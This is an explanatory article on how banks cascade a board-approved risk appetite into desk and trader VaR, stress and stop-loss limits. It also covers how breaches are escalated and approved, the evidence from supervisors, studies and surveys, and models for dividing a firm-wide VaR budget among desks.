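# How banks turn a firm-wide risk appetite into desk and trader limits, where those limits failed, and what AI developers could take from them

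## How a bank's risk appetite becomes a trader's limit

A bank that trades bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) loses money when prices move against it. The board of directors cannot approve each trade, so it decides how much risk the whole bank may take, and managers divide that amount into limits for business lines, trading desks and individual traders. A trading desk is the smallest organised group of traders with its own business, books and limits, such as the people who trade European government bonds. The layers of limits, from the whole firm down to a single trader's positions, are called the bank's limit hierarchy.

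Large banks had such limits long before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, a 1998 chapter of its manual for bank examiners, already describes firm-wide limits that the board approves. But Patricia Jackson of the accounting firm EY recalls in the World Economic Forum's *Why bank boards should set risk appetites* that before the crisis, banks often stated their overall risk appetite too vaguely, or with too many measures, for a board to hold managers to account. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, responded to this problem in 2013 with its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework*, which also gave regulators and banks a common vocabulary.

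### Capacity, appetite, limit and profile

The Board defines risk capacity as the most risk a bank can take on with its current resources before it breaches a constraint. These constraints include capital and liquidity rules, the quality of the bank's systems and staff, and its obligations to depositors, shareholders and customers. Risk appetite is the total level and types of risk the bank is willing to take on within that capacity to carry out its business plan. Risk limits are the quantitative measures that allocate the appetite to business lines, legal entities, types of risk and concentrations. The risk profile is an assessment of the bank's actual exposures at a point in time.

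A bank chooses a risk appetite below its capacity, which is its estimate of how much risk it can survive, to leave a margin in case that estimate is wrong. Managers compare the bank's risk profile with both, and at each lower level they compare measured risk with the limit. A trader with a limit of $2 million and measured risk of $1.5 million is using 75% of the limit. Above 100%, the trader is in breach, whether new trades or market moves caused the increase.

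The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer draft the risk appetite, and the board approves it. The three executives then translate it into limits for business lines and legal entities (subsidiaries with their own capital and often their own regulator). Business heads answer for the risk in their units and must report breaches promptly. The chief risk officer's staff monitor the limits separately, and internal auditors check whether the arrangement works. The Federal Reserve wants the monitoring staff to be fully independent of the trading function, because traders who measure their own risk have a reason to understate it.

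The Financial Stability Board observes that directors who approve an appetite statement tend to understand it better than directors who only "note" one, and it suggests that supervisors read board minutes for signs of rubber-stamping. It also says that when a business line wants a larger limit, the bank should either increase its capacity, cut risk in another business, or transfer an unused part of another business's limit. If the firm-wide appetite stays fixed, a larger limit for one business has to come from another's.

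### Measuring the risk

The most common measure of trading risk is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has only a small, stated chance of exceeding. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $100 million, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. Deutsche Bank's *Pillar 3 Report as of December 31, 2025*, a risk disclosure that regulators require, describes the usual method, historical simulation. The bank calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost under each day's market changes over the past year, then ranks the results. The VaR is near the second- or third-worst result.

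DBS's *Risk management*, a chapter of the Singaporean bank's 2025 annual report, sets out limits on one-day expected shortfall at 97.5%, which is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. If returns follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, this number is almost the same as a 99% VaR, at 2.34 standard deviations against 2.33. The two measures differ more when rare losses are very large. Suppose a position earns a little on most days but has a 0.5% chance each day of losing $50 million. Its 99% VaR is zero, because the loss is rarer than one day in a hundred. Its 97.5% expected shortfall is about $10 million, because the $50 million loss makes up a fifth of the worst 2.5% of cases. Even that figure depends on the data, because a 250-day history would contain no such loss more than a quarter of the time, and historical simulation would then show no loss under either measure.

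Banks check their VaR models by backtesting, comparing each day's estimate with the result that followed. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is a backtesting exception. A correct 99% one-day VaR model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. DBS had five in 2025, which it attributed partly to market turmoil over tariffs. If exceptions fall independently, a correct model would produce five or more in about one year in nine, so the count alone is weak evidence against the model. Goldman Sachs had two in the second quarter of 2025, none in the third and one in the fourth, according to Risk.net's *Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4*. An exception is different from a limit breach, because a desk can lose more than its VaR estimate even when that estimate was well inside its limit.

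Deutsche Bank itself describes several weaknesses of VaR. The measure relies on past prices, which may mislead. It understated losses in 2008 and could overstate them just after the COVID-19 turmoil. Its one-day horizon is too short for positions that the bank cannot sell in a day. VaR does not measure how large losses might be on the worst 1% of days, an end-of-day figure misses risk that traders take and close during the day, and the model leaves out some risks. UBS, the Swiss bank, states in its 2025 annual report that no single measure can cover every risk in a portfolio.

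Banks therefore limit several things at once. One is sensitivity, the gain or loss from a small specified move in a price or rate. A $100 million bond portfolio that loses about 8% when interest rates rise by one percentage point loses about $80,000 when they rise by a hundredth of a point, and this calculation requires no assumption about how volatile rates will be. A stress limit caps the loss in a specified bad scenario. UBS varies the length of its scenarios with the time it would need to sell or hedge each kind of position in a crisis, which corrects one defect of a one-day VaR. Caps on position size and concentration guard against owning too much of one thing, even when the model treats a large position as safe because another position seems to offset it. A stop-loss requires a trader to cut a position or explain it to a manager once the desk or trader has already lost a set amount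 over a day or a month. DBS has "loss triggers for management action" of this sort.

### The layers

The measures change on the way down the hierarchy. Arrangements differ from bank to bank, but a typical one looks like this:

| Layer | Who usually sets the limit | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Whole firm | Board | Loss in a severe scenario, VaR |
| Business line or legal entity | Chief executive, chief risk officer, chief financial officer | Share of the firm's stress loss, VaR |
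| Asset class | Market risk managers | VaR or expected shortfall by type of risk, sensitivities, concentration by country or issuer |
| Desk | Market risk managers, with the business head | VaR or expected shortfall, sensitivities, stress losses for the desk's own products, stop-loss |
| Trader | Head of desk, inside the desk's limits | VaR, sensitivities, position size, stop-loss |
| Position | Head of desk or market risk managers | Size, share of one bond or share issue, loss if the issuer defaults |

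A firm-wide risk appetite needs a measure that adds up across products as different as currency options and corporate bonds, such as a loss in money. In a survey cited in Jackson's World Economic Forum article, 76% of 53 banks used some estimate of extreme loss as a core measure of appetite. A trader needs a number to check before making a trade. A limit on the number of bonds is easier to check than a limit on the desk's VaR, because few traders can work out in their heads how a new trade would change the VaR.

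At Deutsche Bank the Management Board, made up of the bank's top executives, sets group-wide limits on VaR, on losses in stress tests and on economic capital, the bank's own estimate of the capital it needs to absorb extreme losses. The risk function allocates these limits to divisions and business units according to their business plans. Risk managers assigned to each business then divide the unit's share among portfolios, regions and types of market risk. DBS sets its market risk limits by business unit, by entity or location and, where applicable, by desk. A desk can therefore fall under two sets of limits. Bond traders in London, for example, may have to stay within the limits of both a global bond business and the London subsidiary, so the tighter limit determines how much risk they can take.

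Adding limits eventually stops making a bank safer because somebody has to monitor them all, and the Financial Stability Board asks banks to weigh broader coverage against that work. The size of the limits matters as much as their number. In its 1997 handbook *Risk Management of Financial Derivatives*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, tells examiners to look for limits that are too loose or too tight. A desk whose limit is far above its normal use can double its risk without anyone having to discuss it, while people stop taking a limit seriously if traders exceed it often. The OCC also says the limits together should leave the bank sound even if every unit uses its limits in full.

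Limits can also be hard or soft. A desk or trader needs approval before exceeding a hard limit, and must cut risk if they exceed it without approval. A soft limit is a warning level, and exceeding it requires only a report or a discussion. A written delegation of authority states which post may set, raise or waive each limit, and up to what size.

### From $20 billion to one trader

To show the arithmetic, this example starts from the figures in Jackson's World Economic Forum article, changed from pounds to dollars. Everything below the firm-wide level is invented.

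A bank estimates that its risk capacity, the most it could lose in an extreme year and remain viable, is $20 billion. The board sets the risk appetite at a loss of $10 billion in a severe year. Executives assign $8 billion of this to lending and other risks, which leaves $2 billion for trading.

A yearly loss in a hypothetical scenario is poorly suited to daily control, so the risk function also gives the trading business a one-day 99% VaR limit of $100 million. No formula sets that number, but the bank can roughly check it against the $2 billion stress limit. If daily results are independent and normally distributed, risk grows with the square root of time, so $100 million a day becomes $100 million × √250, or about $1.6 billion, over a year of 250 trading days. That is within the $2 billion limit. But in a severe year, bad days tend to cluster and the square-root rule gives too low a figure,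 so the bank keeps the stress limit alongside the VaR limit.

The figure of $100 million suits a very large dealer. Risk.net's *Goldman's VAR climbs to $98 million in Q1* reports that Goldman Sachs's daily VaR averaged $98 million that quarter, up from $83 million the quarter before. UBS's averaged only $10 million in 2025, excluding some positions inherited from Credit Suisse. UBS measures VaR at 95% confidence, which gives a smaller number than 99% for the same portfolio.

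The trading business then divides its $100 million among desks. The desks' limits can add up to more than $100 million because desks rarely all lose money on the same day. The diversification benefit is the difference between the sum of the parts' measured risks and the measured risk of the whole firm. At UBS in 2025, the divisions' average VaRs added up to $16 million and the firm's average VaR was $10 million, so the benefit was $6 million.

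Suppose one trader on an equity desk receives a VaR limit of $2 million. The trader holds a portfolio of shares with a daily volatility of 1%, meaning that the standard deviation of its daily return is 1%. Under a normal distribution, the return falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its average on 1% of days. With an average daily return close to zero, the VaR is therefore

position × 2.33 × 0.01,

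and the largest position that keeps it within $2 million is $2 million ÷ 0.0233, or about $86 million.

If volatility rises to 2%, the VaR of the same $86 million portfolio doubles to $4 million. The trader is now in breach at twice the limit without having made a trade, and has to sell half the portfolio to comply. If the shares fall by 10% in a day, the loss is $8.6 million, more than four times the VaR limit. Share prices have fallen that much in a day, although a normal distribution with 1% volatility makes it practically impossible. A stress limit on the portfolio would make the trader allow for such a fall.

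### Why the firm caps its traders

Traders share in gains but not in large losses. Suppose a trader's bonus is 10% of any profit, and the trader can bet on a coin toss that wins or loses the bank $20 million. On average the trader makes $1 million. The bank keeps $18 million if it wins and loses $20 million otherwise, so on average it loses $1 million. A bet ten times as large multiplies both averages by ten, but the worst outcome for the trader is still losing the job. Without a cap, the trader's best choice is the largest bet available. The OCC makes this point about derivatives in particular, which can tempt employees into excessive risk because they can bring in large profits quickly.

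A bank can soften the incentive by tying pay to risk and to results over several years, but it cannot remove the incentive, since no employee could repay a loss of $200 million. Jackson notes in her World Economic Forum article that Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien proposed in the 1990s that banks commit in advance to a maximum loss and pay a penalty if they exceeded it. Regulators did not pursue the idea, largely because nobody could credibly punish a bank that had already failed. A limit avoids this difficulty because it applies before the loss. Jackson sees the cascade of appetites as a chain of such commitments, from business heads to the board and from the board to its regulator. She considers it useful because directors cannot see all the risk that managers take.

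Banks would need limits even if every trader were prudent and had no pay incentive to take too much risk. A trader on the equity desk does not know what the credit desk holds, and two positions that are sensible on their own can be the same bet. Someone who can see the whole bank's positions therefore has to decide how large each desk's positions can be.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether limits achieve this in practice. Bank policies, risk reports and surveys show what managers are supposed to do about a breach and, less reliably, what they do. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions about traders and markets, and are only as reliable as those assumptions. Regulatory data cover many trading desks on ordinary days but cannot show why a desk stayed below its limit. Statistical tests can show that a bank understated its risk, but seldom whether it did so deliberately.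 Loss records from crises show how far desks lost money simultaneously. Investigations give the best evidence of what people knew and said at the time, but they exist only where something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often limits fail.

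## What policies, risk reports and surveys say about breaches and temporary excesses

A bank with hundreds of limits should expect breaches. If traders exceed each of 300 limits on 1% of days, and the breaches are independent, about 95% of days will have at least one breach. Banks therefore decide in advance whom the risk staff must tell about a breach, who may allow it to continue, and for how long.

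### Hard limits, soft limits and thresholds

Banks often set both a soft limit, which is only a warning level, and a hard limit on the same measure. They call these the amber and red thresholds. *Managing Risk in Cards Portfolios* (Eder, Labonne and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve study of credit-card lending, gives the example of an amber threshold of 1.2% and a red threshold of 1.4%. At 1.3%, the bank watches the measure more closely and has time to plan what it will do if the measure reaches 1.4%. Some banks have only the red threshold.

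Bankers do not use the term "hard limit" consistently. IACPM's *Concentration Limit Frameworks and Linkages to Risk Appetite* (2024), a survey by an international association of credit portfolio managers, defines a limit as hard if a breach requires a plan to mitigate or reduce the risk. Under that definition, a bank could respond to a breach by letting loans run off over two years, and nobody would need to have approved the breach beforehand. A trader would probably take "hard limit" to mean something stricter.

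A breach can come from a new trade or from a move in the market. A trader who buys too many shares could have checked the limit first, and software can block the order. But a trader's measured risk can also rise past the limit without a new trade, because share prices have become more volatile. Lenders have the same problem when a rating agency downgrades a borrower or a currency falls. Banks usually treat the two kinds of breach differently. That is fair when deciding whether to penalise the trader, but the cause is a poor guide to whether the position should shrink, because the bank can lose just as much either way. A trader can also be partly responsible for a breach caused by the market, since someone who uses 98% of a VaR limit has chosen a position that a small rise in volatility will push over it.

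### One breach, step by step

A bank's written delegation of authority might allow the following temporary excesses. The figures are invented.

| Post | Largest excess it may approve | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| Head of desk | None, but may move unused limit between the desk's traders | Not applicable |
| Market risk manager | 25% above the limit | 5 trading days |
| Chief risk officer | 50% above the limit | 20 trading days |
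| Board's risk committee | Any excess over the firm-wide limit | Until its next meeting |

The head of a desk cannot approve an excess because their bonus depends partly on the desk's profits. More senior people can approve larger excesses because they can see more of the bank's other positions.

For example, a trader with a VaR limit of $2 million might hold $65 million of shares. With daily volatility of 1%, the VaR is about $1.5 million, or 76% of the limit. On Monday volatility rises to 1.1% and limit use to 83%, which is above the amber threshold of 80%, so the risk staff send the trader a warning. On Wednesday volatility reaches 1.6%. The VaR is now $2.4 million, or 121% of the limit.

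The risk staff detect the breach in their overnight calculation. The next morning they send the trader, the head of desk and the market risk manager a notice giving the limit, the measured risk and the cause. To comply, the trader has to sell about $11 million of shares, and proposes to do so over a week because buyers are scarce and a quick sale would fetch a worse price. The head of desk has no unused limit to transfer to the trader.

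The market risk manager can insist on an immediate sale or approve a temporary excess. The excess is within the manager's authority, which ends at a VaR of $2.5 million. Before approving it, the manager checks that the equity business as a whole is still within its own limit. If another desk is using less than its limit, the bank is carrying no more risk than it planned to. The manager then approves a ceiling of $2.5 million for five trading days, on condition that the trader buys nothing more. If volatility rises to 1.8% before the trader sells, the VaR will be $2.7 million and the chief risk officer will have to decide.

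By the fifth day the trader has sold $6 million of shares and volatility has eased to 1.5%. The VaR is $2.06 million, still slightly over the limit. The approval has expired, so the trader has to sell more that day or make a new request. A bank that lets the same manager renew an excess indefinitely in effect lets that manager raise the limit, so a sensible policy sends the second request to someone more senior.

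Finally, the risk staff record the cause, the approval and the date on which the trader came back within the limit. During the excess, the trader was using 121% of the original limit but 97% of the temporary ceiling, so a director who was shown only the second figure would not know about the excess. The record also lets people notice repeated excesses. One in a year may be bad luck, but eight suggest that the limit is too small for the business or that the trader does not take it seriously.

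### JPMorgan's policy in 2012

JPMorgan had written rules of this kind in 2012, when traders in its London office exceeded several limits and lost the bank more than $6 billion. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the bank sorted its limits into Level 1 and Level 2. Its policy specified whom the risk staff had to notify of a breach and what the notice had to contain. The people who had set a limit could approve a one-off excess.

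That last rule is sound on paper. It stops a middle manager from waiving a limit that the chief executive has set, and it keeps the limit unchanged after an exception is granted. It also implies that a business without an approval had to come back within its limit, since an approval is only necessary if staying above the limit is otherwise forbidden.

A policy cannot show how carefully people applied it. If a rule requires only approval, an executive who receives many notices can comply by approving an excess after an hour of questions or with a one-line email. JPMorgan had its losses even though it had thought about who should be told of a breach and who should decide what to do about it.

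### Must a breach lead to a cut?

People in banking disagree about what should happen after a breach. Some hold that the trader must cut risk. Others hold that the breach should start a discussion, which may end in a cut, a temporary excess or a higher limit. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, took the second view when he spoke to the Senate.

The case for a forced cut rests largely on who takes part in that discussion. The trader knows the position best and usually wants to keep it, and if it has lost money, it probably looks cheap to them. The risk manager knows less, earns nothing from the position and has to win the argument every time. The bank set the limit before anyone had this position to defend, which is a good reason to trust the earlier judgement over the later one.

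A bank that considers excesses one desk at a time can also lose track of the total. Suppose ten desks have limits of $10 million each and all ten get permission to run at 130%. Their combined permitted risk rises from $100 million to $130 million. Nobody decided that the bank should take $30 million more risk, because each approval covered only $3 million.

One reason for a discussion is that measured risk rises on many desks at once when markets become volatile. In the example above, a rise in volatility from 1% to 1.6% would force the trader to sell more than a sixth of the portfolio. If traders at other banks hold the same shares under the same kind of limit, they will all sell into a falling market, which lowers the price further, raises volatility and causes more breaches. An immediate cut can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. A trader who has bought one bond and sold a similar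 one short has little exposure to interest rates. If the trader sells only the first bond because it is easier to trade, a large short position in the second remains.

Strict enforcement may also lead managers to ask for looser limits. If every breach forces a sale, the head of a business will want a limit that the business never reaches.

Few people who favour forced cuts would forbid every exception, and a discussion has to end at some point, so in practice the two approaches differ mainly in what happens when nobody decides. If the rule is to cut unless someone approves an excess, a trader whose e-mail goes unanswered has to sell, whereas a rule to discuss lets the trader keep the position. Cutting by default seems better for most trading limits, because delay usually suits the person who wants to keep the position. The danger of selling into a falling market is a good reason for a bank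 to approve temporary excesses quickly, but a weak reason to let a breach continue by default.

### What supervisors require

The OCC, which supervises US national banks, partly agrees with Dimon. *Corporate and Risk Governance*, its handbook for examiners, describes limits as "tools that management can adjust when conditions or risk appetites change". But the handbook also calls for a process to authorise and document exceptions and, where appropriate, for action plans from managers when a business approaches or breaches a limit. An OCC examiner would therefore expect a written record of a discussion.

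The OCC goes further in its 2014 guidelines for large banks. Under them, a bank should set its limits at levels that prompt managers and directors to reduce risk before it threatens earnings, liquidity or capital. The bank should rank breaches by severity and decide in advance when to inform the board, the business, the risk function, the internal auditors and the OCC. It has to describe in writing how it has resolved or will resolve a breach. Breaches should also have consequences that depend on how large and frequent they are and whether they recur. The guidelines set no deadline for a cut and no ceiling on a temporary excess, so a bank could comply with them under either of the rules compared above.

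The Financial Stability Board, whose members include British and EU authorities, leaves similar discretion. Its principles require the chief risk officer to tell the board and the chief executive promptly of any material breach that could take the bank beyond its risk appetite. The chief executive must also have a policy for notifying the supervisor of serious breaches. Executives have to act in good time, but they need to reduce the risk only "where necessary". The European Banking Authority's 2021 guidelines on internal governance are more specific about the analysis. Under them, the risk function should find the cause of a breach and compare the cost of closing, reducing or hedging the position with the potential cost of keeping it. The market risk manager in the example did something similar, which gives the people discussing a breach a definite question to answer.

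US supervision is becoming lighter. The guidelines cover banks with at least $50 billion of assets, and in December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion. KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026) estimates that this would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to 8. The published guidelines still had the $50 billion threshold on August 24, 2026. On August 27, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, finalised rules that direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, according to Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* contrasts these risks with concerns about process and documentation.

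Examiners will probably have less reason to object to unreported breaches that have caused no losses, because these look like a matter of process and documentation. But a breach is most useful as a warning before it causes a loss.

### What four banks did with their credit-card limits

Outsiders rarely see how a bank handles its limits from month to month. Eder and colleagues had access to the monthly reports that risk staff at four large US consumer banks wrote for managers and shared with regulators from 2014 to 2021. They extracted the figures with software and checked every breach by hand. Each bank tracked between 40 and 150 measures of its credit-card business, such as the share of borrowers with poor credit records. The paper focuses on 79 measures that relate to outstanding balances.

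The median measure stood at 73% of its red threshold, and the banks often aimed for 70–80%. Many measures lay between the median and 100%, and very few exceeded 100%. This pattern would appear if managers held risk back as it approached the threshold, or if they had set the thresholds comfortably above the risk they already intended to take. It therefore does not prove that the thresholds restrained anybody.

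Eder and colleagues call breaches rare, and they found no more than two in any month among the measures they could follow throughout the period. But in their full sample, about 7% of monthly readings before April 2020 and nearly 10% afterwards were above the red threshold. At the earlier rate, a bank with 100 measures would have about seven in breach in an average month. The median breach exceeded the threshold by 16%, so a measure with a ceiling of 10% would typically have reached 11.6%.

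The count is high partly because breaches lasted. By the study's estimates, a measure in breach had about a 56% chance of being in breach again the next month, compared with less than 2% for a measure that had been below 70% of its threshold. If the 56% chance stayed constant, the average breach would last a little over two months.

A bank can end a breach by reducing the risk or by raising the threshold. Banks changed a given threshold in about 12% of the months that followed a breach and about 5% of other months. A threshold was about as likely to be changed when the measure had reached 90–100% of it as when the measure had exceeded it, so managers did not always wait for a breach.

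The chance that the bank would loosen the threshold was 1.2% after a month below 70% use and 7.6% after a breach. The chance of tightening rose less, from 2.0% to 4.7%. The head of the card business needed the risk staff's agreement to loosen a threshold. A higher threshold may be reasonable if the bank has decided to expand its card lending, but it removes a breach from the next report without removing any risk. People who favour forced cuts fear that discussions after a breach will lead to this.

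The study concludes that most breaches led to remediation, such as tighter lending standards. The banks' reports contained remediation plans, and the banks usually left their thresholds unchanged. But the statistical analysis covers breaches and threshold changes, not what the banks did to reduce risk, so it cannot show how many plans worked or how quickly.

During the pandemic, US unemployment reached 13%, which would normally mean many more unpaid card debts, but government payments raised many people's incomes and the usual relationship broke down. After April 2020, how far a measure was below its threshold no longer helped predict whether the threshold would change, and only a breach did. The researchers suggest that managers were reluctant to move thresholds when they could not trust their models. They also say changes were less common in this period, but their summary figures show changes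 in about 10% of monthly readings after April 2020 and 6% before. Thresholds that adjust automatically may account for some of the difference.

These findings concern lending, and only some are likely to apply to trading. Cardholders borrow on credit lines that the bank has already granted, so tighter standards take months to change the whole portfolio. A trader can sell shares in most large companies within a day, so a two-month breach on an equity desk would be much harder to excuse. Managers in both businesses are probably tempted to raise a limit instead of cutting a position, since raising it spares them from giving up income.

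### What banks tell surveys

Surveys cover more banks than the card study, but they rely on what firms choose to say about themselves. In 2024, IACPM surveyed 61 financial institutions, 49 of them banks, and did not verify their answers. The table shows the share of 51 firms that described each type of credit limit as hard or soft, using IACPM's loose definition of a hard limit.

| Type of credit limit | Hard | Soft |
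|---|---|---|
| One corporate borrower or group | 80% | 14% |
| Industry | 73% | 20% |
| Government borrowers | 69% | 12% |
| Region | 41% | 22% |
| Maturity of loans | 29% | 2% |

The shares do not add up to 100%, presumably because some firms lack that type of limit or did not answer. Hard limits outnumbered soft ones in every category. Firms were most likely to have a hard limit on a single borrower, whose default could cause a large loss by itself.

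Some firms added comments that blur the distinction between hard and soft limits. Marcia Banks (2024), the association's deputy executive director, included several in a presentation of the results. One respondent wrote that discussions about soft limits become increasingly difficult until the limits are, in practice, hard. Another said that the firm could convert a regional limit into a hard one if necessary. Repeated exceptions can also weaken a hard limit.

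In 37 of 52 firms, the board reviewed and approved the limits as part of setting the risk appetite. Most firms required a loan to satisfy the limits at every level, while 14% let one limit override the others. After a breach, the heads of origination, who run the lending business, most often drew up the remedy plan. Fewer than a quarter of firms gave that task to the chief risk officer. The people who made the loans know which ones they can sell or renegotiate, but this arrangement also lets the business that caused the breach make the first proposal. Many firms require several people to approve the plan, which reduces that risk.

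Of the 52 firms asked how they reduce risk when a business breaches or nears a limit, 50 chose a discussion with the business line and 42 chose escalation to the credit risk committee. Only three charged the business line whether or not it had paid to reduce the risk. Firms could penalise managers in other ways, such as through bonuses, but the answers suggest that few charge directly for a breach.

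The Risk Management Association's *Learnings From Risk Appetite’s Evolution and Ideas for the Path Forward* (2024) describes an informal survey of 19 US banks that the industry body conducted with the consultancy Oliver Wyman. Most of the banks had roughly 50 to 100 risk appetite measures at board level alone, and several wanted fewer. The number did not depend on the bank's size. Most banks passed the board's limits down partly by explicit division and partly by less formal judgement, so a desk's limit may have no exact arithmetical link to the firm-wide limit.

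Evidence on automation is thinner. Markets Media's *Execution Desks Lack Automated Limits Management* (2026) reports that 46% of firms in a survey by the research company Acuiti had automated how they set limits on clients' trades, while 34% used spreadsheets and 20% relied on e-mail or chat messages. The article gives no sample size, and Acuiti produced that part of its survey with KRM22, which sells software for managing limits. The limits in question apply to customers' orders in futures and options, not to a bank's or broker's own traders. The survey does suggest that approvals can be slow, since more than half of the firms said that checking a client's risk before changing a limit required a conversation between desks.

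None of these surveys included a question about how often firms had failed to report a breach, and a firm would have little reason to answer one honestly. According to the RMA article, regulators who examined the US bank failures of spring 2023 found breaches of risk appetite that staff had not reported or managers had not addressed.

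## Models of how to divide a firm-wide risk budget among desks

A bank with a firm-wide VaR limit has to decide how large its desks' limits can be. If the desk limits add up to the firm's limit, part of the firm's limit will normally go unused, because some desks gain while others lose. If they add up to more, the firm can exceed its limit while every desk stays within its own. Mathematical models can show how large each problem is. Most assume that returns follow a normal distribution, that the bank knows how closely its desks' results move together, and that traders do not exploit weaknesses in the risk measure.

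### Four desks and $100 million

Under a normal distribution with an average daily result of zero, the VaR of the whole firm is

firm VaR = √(Σ ρᵢⱼ × VaRᵢ × VaRⱼ).

The sum runs over every pairing of desks i and j, including each desk with itself. The correlation ρᵢⱼ is 1 if two desks' results always move together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they always move in opposite directions. A desk's correlation with itself is 1.

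Suppose a firm has a VaR limit of $100 million and four desks, which trade interest rates, currencies, shares and corporate bonds. Each desk has the same VaR, v, and each pair of desks has a correlation of 0.2. The square of the firm's VaR is the sum of 16 terms. Four terms pair a desk with itself and equal v², and the other twelve pair two different desks and equal 0.2v². The total is 6.4v², so the firm's VaR is √6.4 × v, or about 2.53v. Each desk can therefore have a limit of $100 million ÷ 2.53, or about $39.5 million. The four limits add up to $158 million, which exceeds the firm's limit by the diversification benefit of $58 million.

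A more cautious bank would assume that all four desks could lose money together and give each a $25 million limit. If the correlation were 0.2, the firm's VaR would be only $63 million with every desk at its limit, leaving 37% of the firm's limit unused. The table shows the choice under several assumptions.

| Correlation the bank assumes | Limit per desk | Sum of limits | Firm VaR at full use if the correlation is 0.2 | Firm VaR at full use if it is 0.5 |
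|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.0m | $200m | $126m | $158m |
| 0.2 | $39.5m | $158m | $100m | $125m |
| 0.5 | $31.6m | $126m | $80m | $100m |
| 1 | $25.0m | $100m | $63m | $79m |

A bank that assumes a correlation of 0.2 between desks when the true figure is 0.5 can exceed its firm-wide limit by a quarter even if no desk breaches its own limit. Correlations estimated in calm markets are unreliable in a crisis, when separate desks often lose money together.

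Correlations would be hard to predict even if markets never changed, because they also depend on what the traders buy and sell. Two traders who own shares that tend to rise together have positively correlated results, but the correlation turns negative if one of them bets on a fall instead. Suppose each of the four desks decides independently, with even odds, whether to bet on a rise or a fall in its market. The firm's VaR is $100 million if all four bet the same way, $79 million if one bets against the other three, and $71 million if they split evenly. On average the firm would use about 79% of its limit, even though every desk used all of its own.

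Straßberger (2006), in *Risk Limit Systems and Capital Allocation in Financial Institutions*, lists four demands on a limit hierarchy. The trading division must never exceed its total limit. If the lowest-level portfolios keep to their limits, every level above them must also be within its limit. Each portfolio's limit must apply regardless of the risks that other portfolios take. And the bank must distribute all of the available risk capital. Straßberger shows that while the correlations between portfolios are unknown, a bank cannot guarantee both that the division stays within its total limit and that it uses all of its risk capital, and leaves management to choose between them according to its attitude to risk.

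The formula also does not determine how the desks should share the total. With two uncorrelated desks and a $100 million limit, the bank could give them $60 million and $80 million, or $71 million each. Straßberger would pick the combination with the highest expected profit for the risk. That requires the bank to know how much each desk would earn at each limit, and desk heads who want larger limits have a reason to exaggerate their expected earnings.

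### Thirty traders who choose independently

The unused part of the limit grows with the number of independent traders. In *Risk Capital Allocation using Value at Risk Limits*, Dresel, Härtl and Johanning simulated a trading division with 30 traders and a one-day 99% VaR limit of €3 million. Each trader dealt in one share, with volatilities and correlations based on the 30 shares in Germany's DAX index. The traders predicted the direction of the next day's price correctly 55% of the time, did not know what the others were doing, and always used their own limits in full.

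To keep the total from ever exceeding €3 million, the researchers sized the limits for a day on which all 30 traders bet the same way. Even on this assumption, the limits could add up to €5.04 million because the stocks were not perfectly correlated. Individual limits ranged from about €108,000 to €316,000.

Over 20,000 simulated days, the division used an average of 31.38% of its €3 million limit, or €941,404, and never more than 81%. The traders never all bet the same way, which is unsurprising because 30 coin tosses would all match about once in 537 million attempts. When traders choose independently, related positions reinforce each other about as often as they offset each other, so the correlations between traders average out to nearly zero. If they were exactly zero, the formula would give a VaR of about €0.95 million, close to the simulated average. Managers could not have increased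 the division's use of its limit by moving unused limits between traders, because every trader was already using 100%.

Perold's *Capital Allocation in Financial Firms* (2001) reports that a New York investment bank with 20 trading businesses needed only 29.8% of the risk capital that the businesses would have needed separately. Dresel and colleagues cite this figure and consider it close to their own 31.38%, but the two percentages have different denominators. Perold's is the total the businesses would have needed separately, whereas theirs is the firm's limit. As a share of the traders' limits, which sum to €5.04 million, average use in the simulation was about 19%.

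The real bank still had a very large diversification benefit. Twenty equal businesses with no correlation would need 22% of the stand-alone sum, and an average correlation of about 0.04 would raise that to 29.8%. When correlations are this low, a small error in estimating them changes the total a lot. At an average of 0.2, the bank would need 49%.

### A treasurer who takes up the slack

In the simulation, the division earned the most when a central authority learned every trader's bet each morning and then set the sizes so that the division used exactly €3 million of VaR. Dresel and colleagues consider this impractical because traders change their positions too often to wait for headquarters. They propose that a treasurer trade after everyone else. The treasurer cannot predict prices and can only buy or sell an index of the 30 shares. If the traders' combined VaR is below €3 million, the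 treasurer normally bets in the same direction as most of them until the total reaches €3 million.

In one version, the traders kept their original limits. In another, the researchers multiplied those limits by 2.5, and the treasurer reduced the total on days when it would otherwise have been too high.

| Arrangement | Average use of the €3m limit | Average daily profit | Standard deviation of profit | Worst daily loss |
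|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traders alone | 31% | €180,000 | €416,000 | €2.1m |
| Treasurer, original limits | 100% | €363,000 | €1,271,000 | €5.6m |
| Treasurer, limits × 2.5 | 100% | €485,000 | €1,278,000 | €4.9m |
| Central authority | 100% | €545,000 | €1,277,000 | €5.5m |

With the original limits, the treasurer doubled the profit but tripled its standard deviation. The treasurer's VaR averaged €2.46 million, compared with €0.94 million for the 30 traders combined, so most of the division's risk came from the one person with no skill at predicting prices. The treasurer made money only by copying the majority of the traders, and earned less than half as much per euro of VaR as they did. Larger limits for the traders worked better because more of the risk came from people with some skill.

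But those larger limits made the bank depend on the treasurer. The traders' combined VaR reached €6.07 million, about twice the division's €3 million limit, before the treasurer reduced it. An index hedge can offset only the part of the traders' risk that moves with the index. At a correlation of 0.8, the best possible hedge removes 40% of the VaR, so the treasurer could bring €5 million down to the limit, but not €6 million. The researchers chose a multiple of 2.5 because with a larger one the treasurer could not have got back to €3 million on some days. In a real bank, the total would also be over the limit until the treasurer had finished trading.

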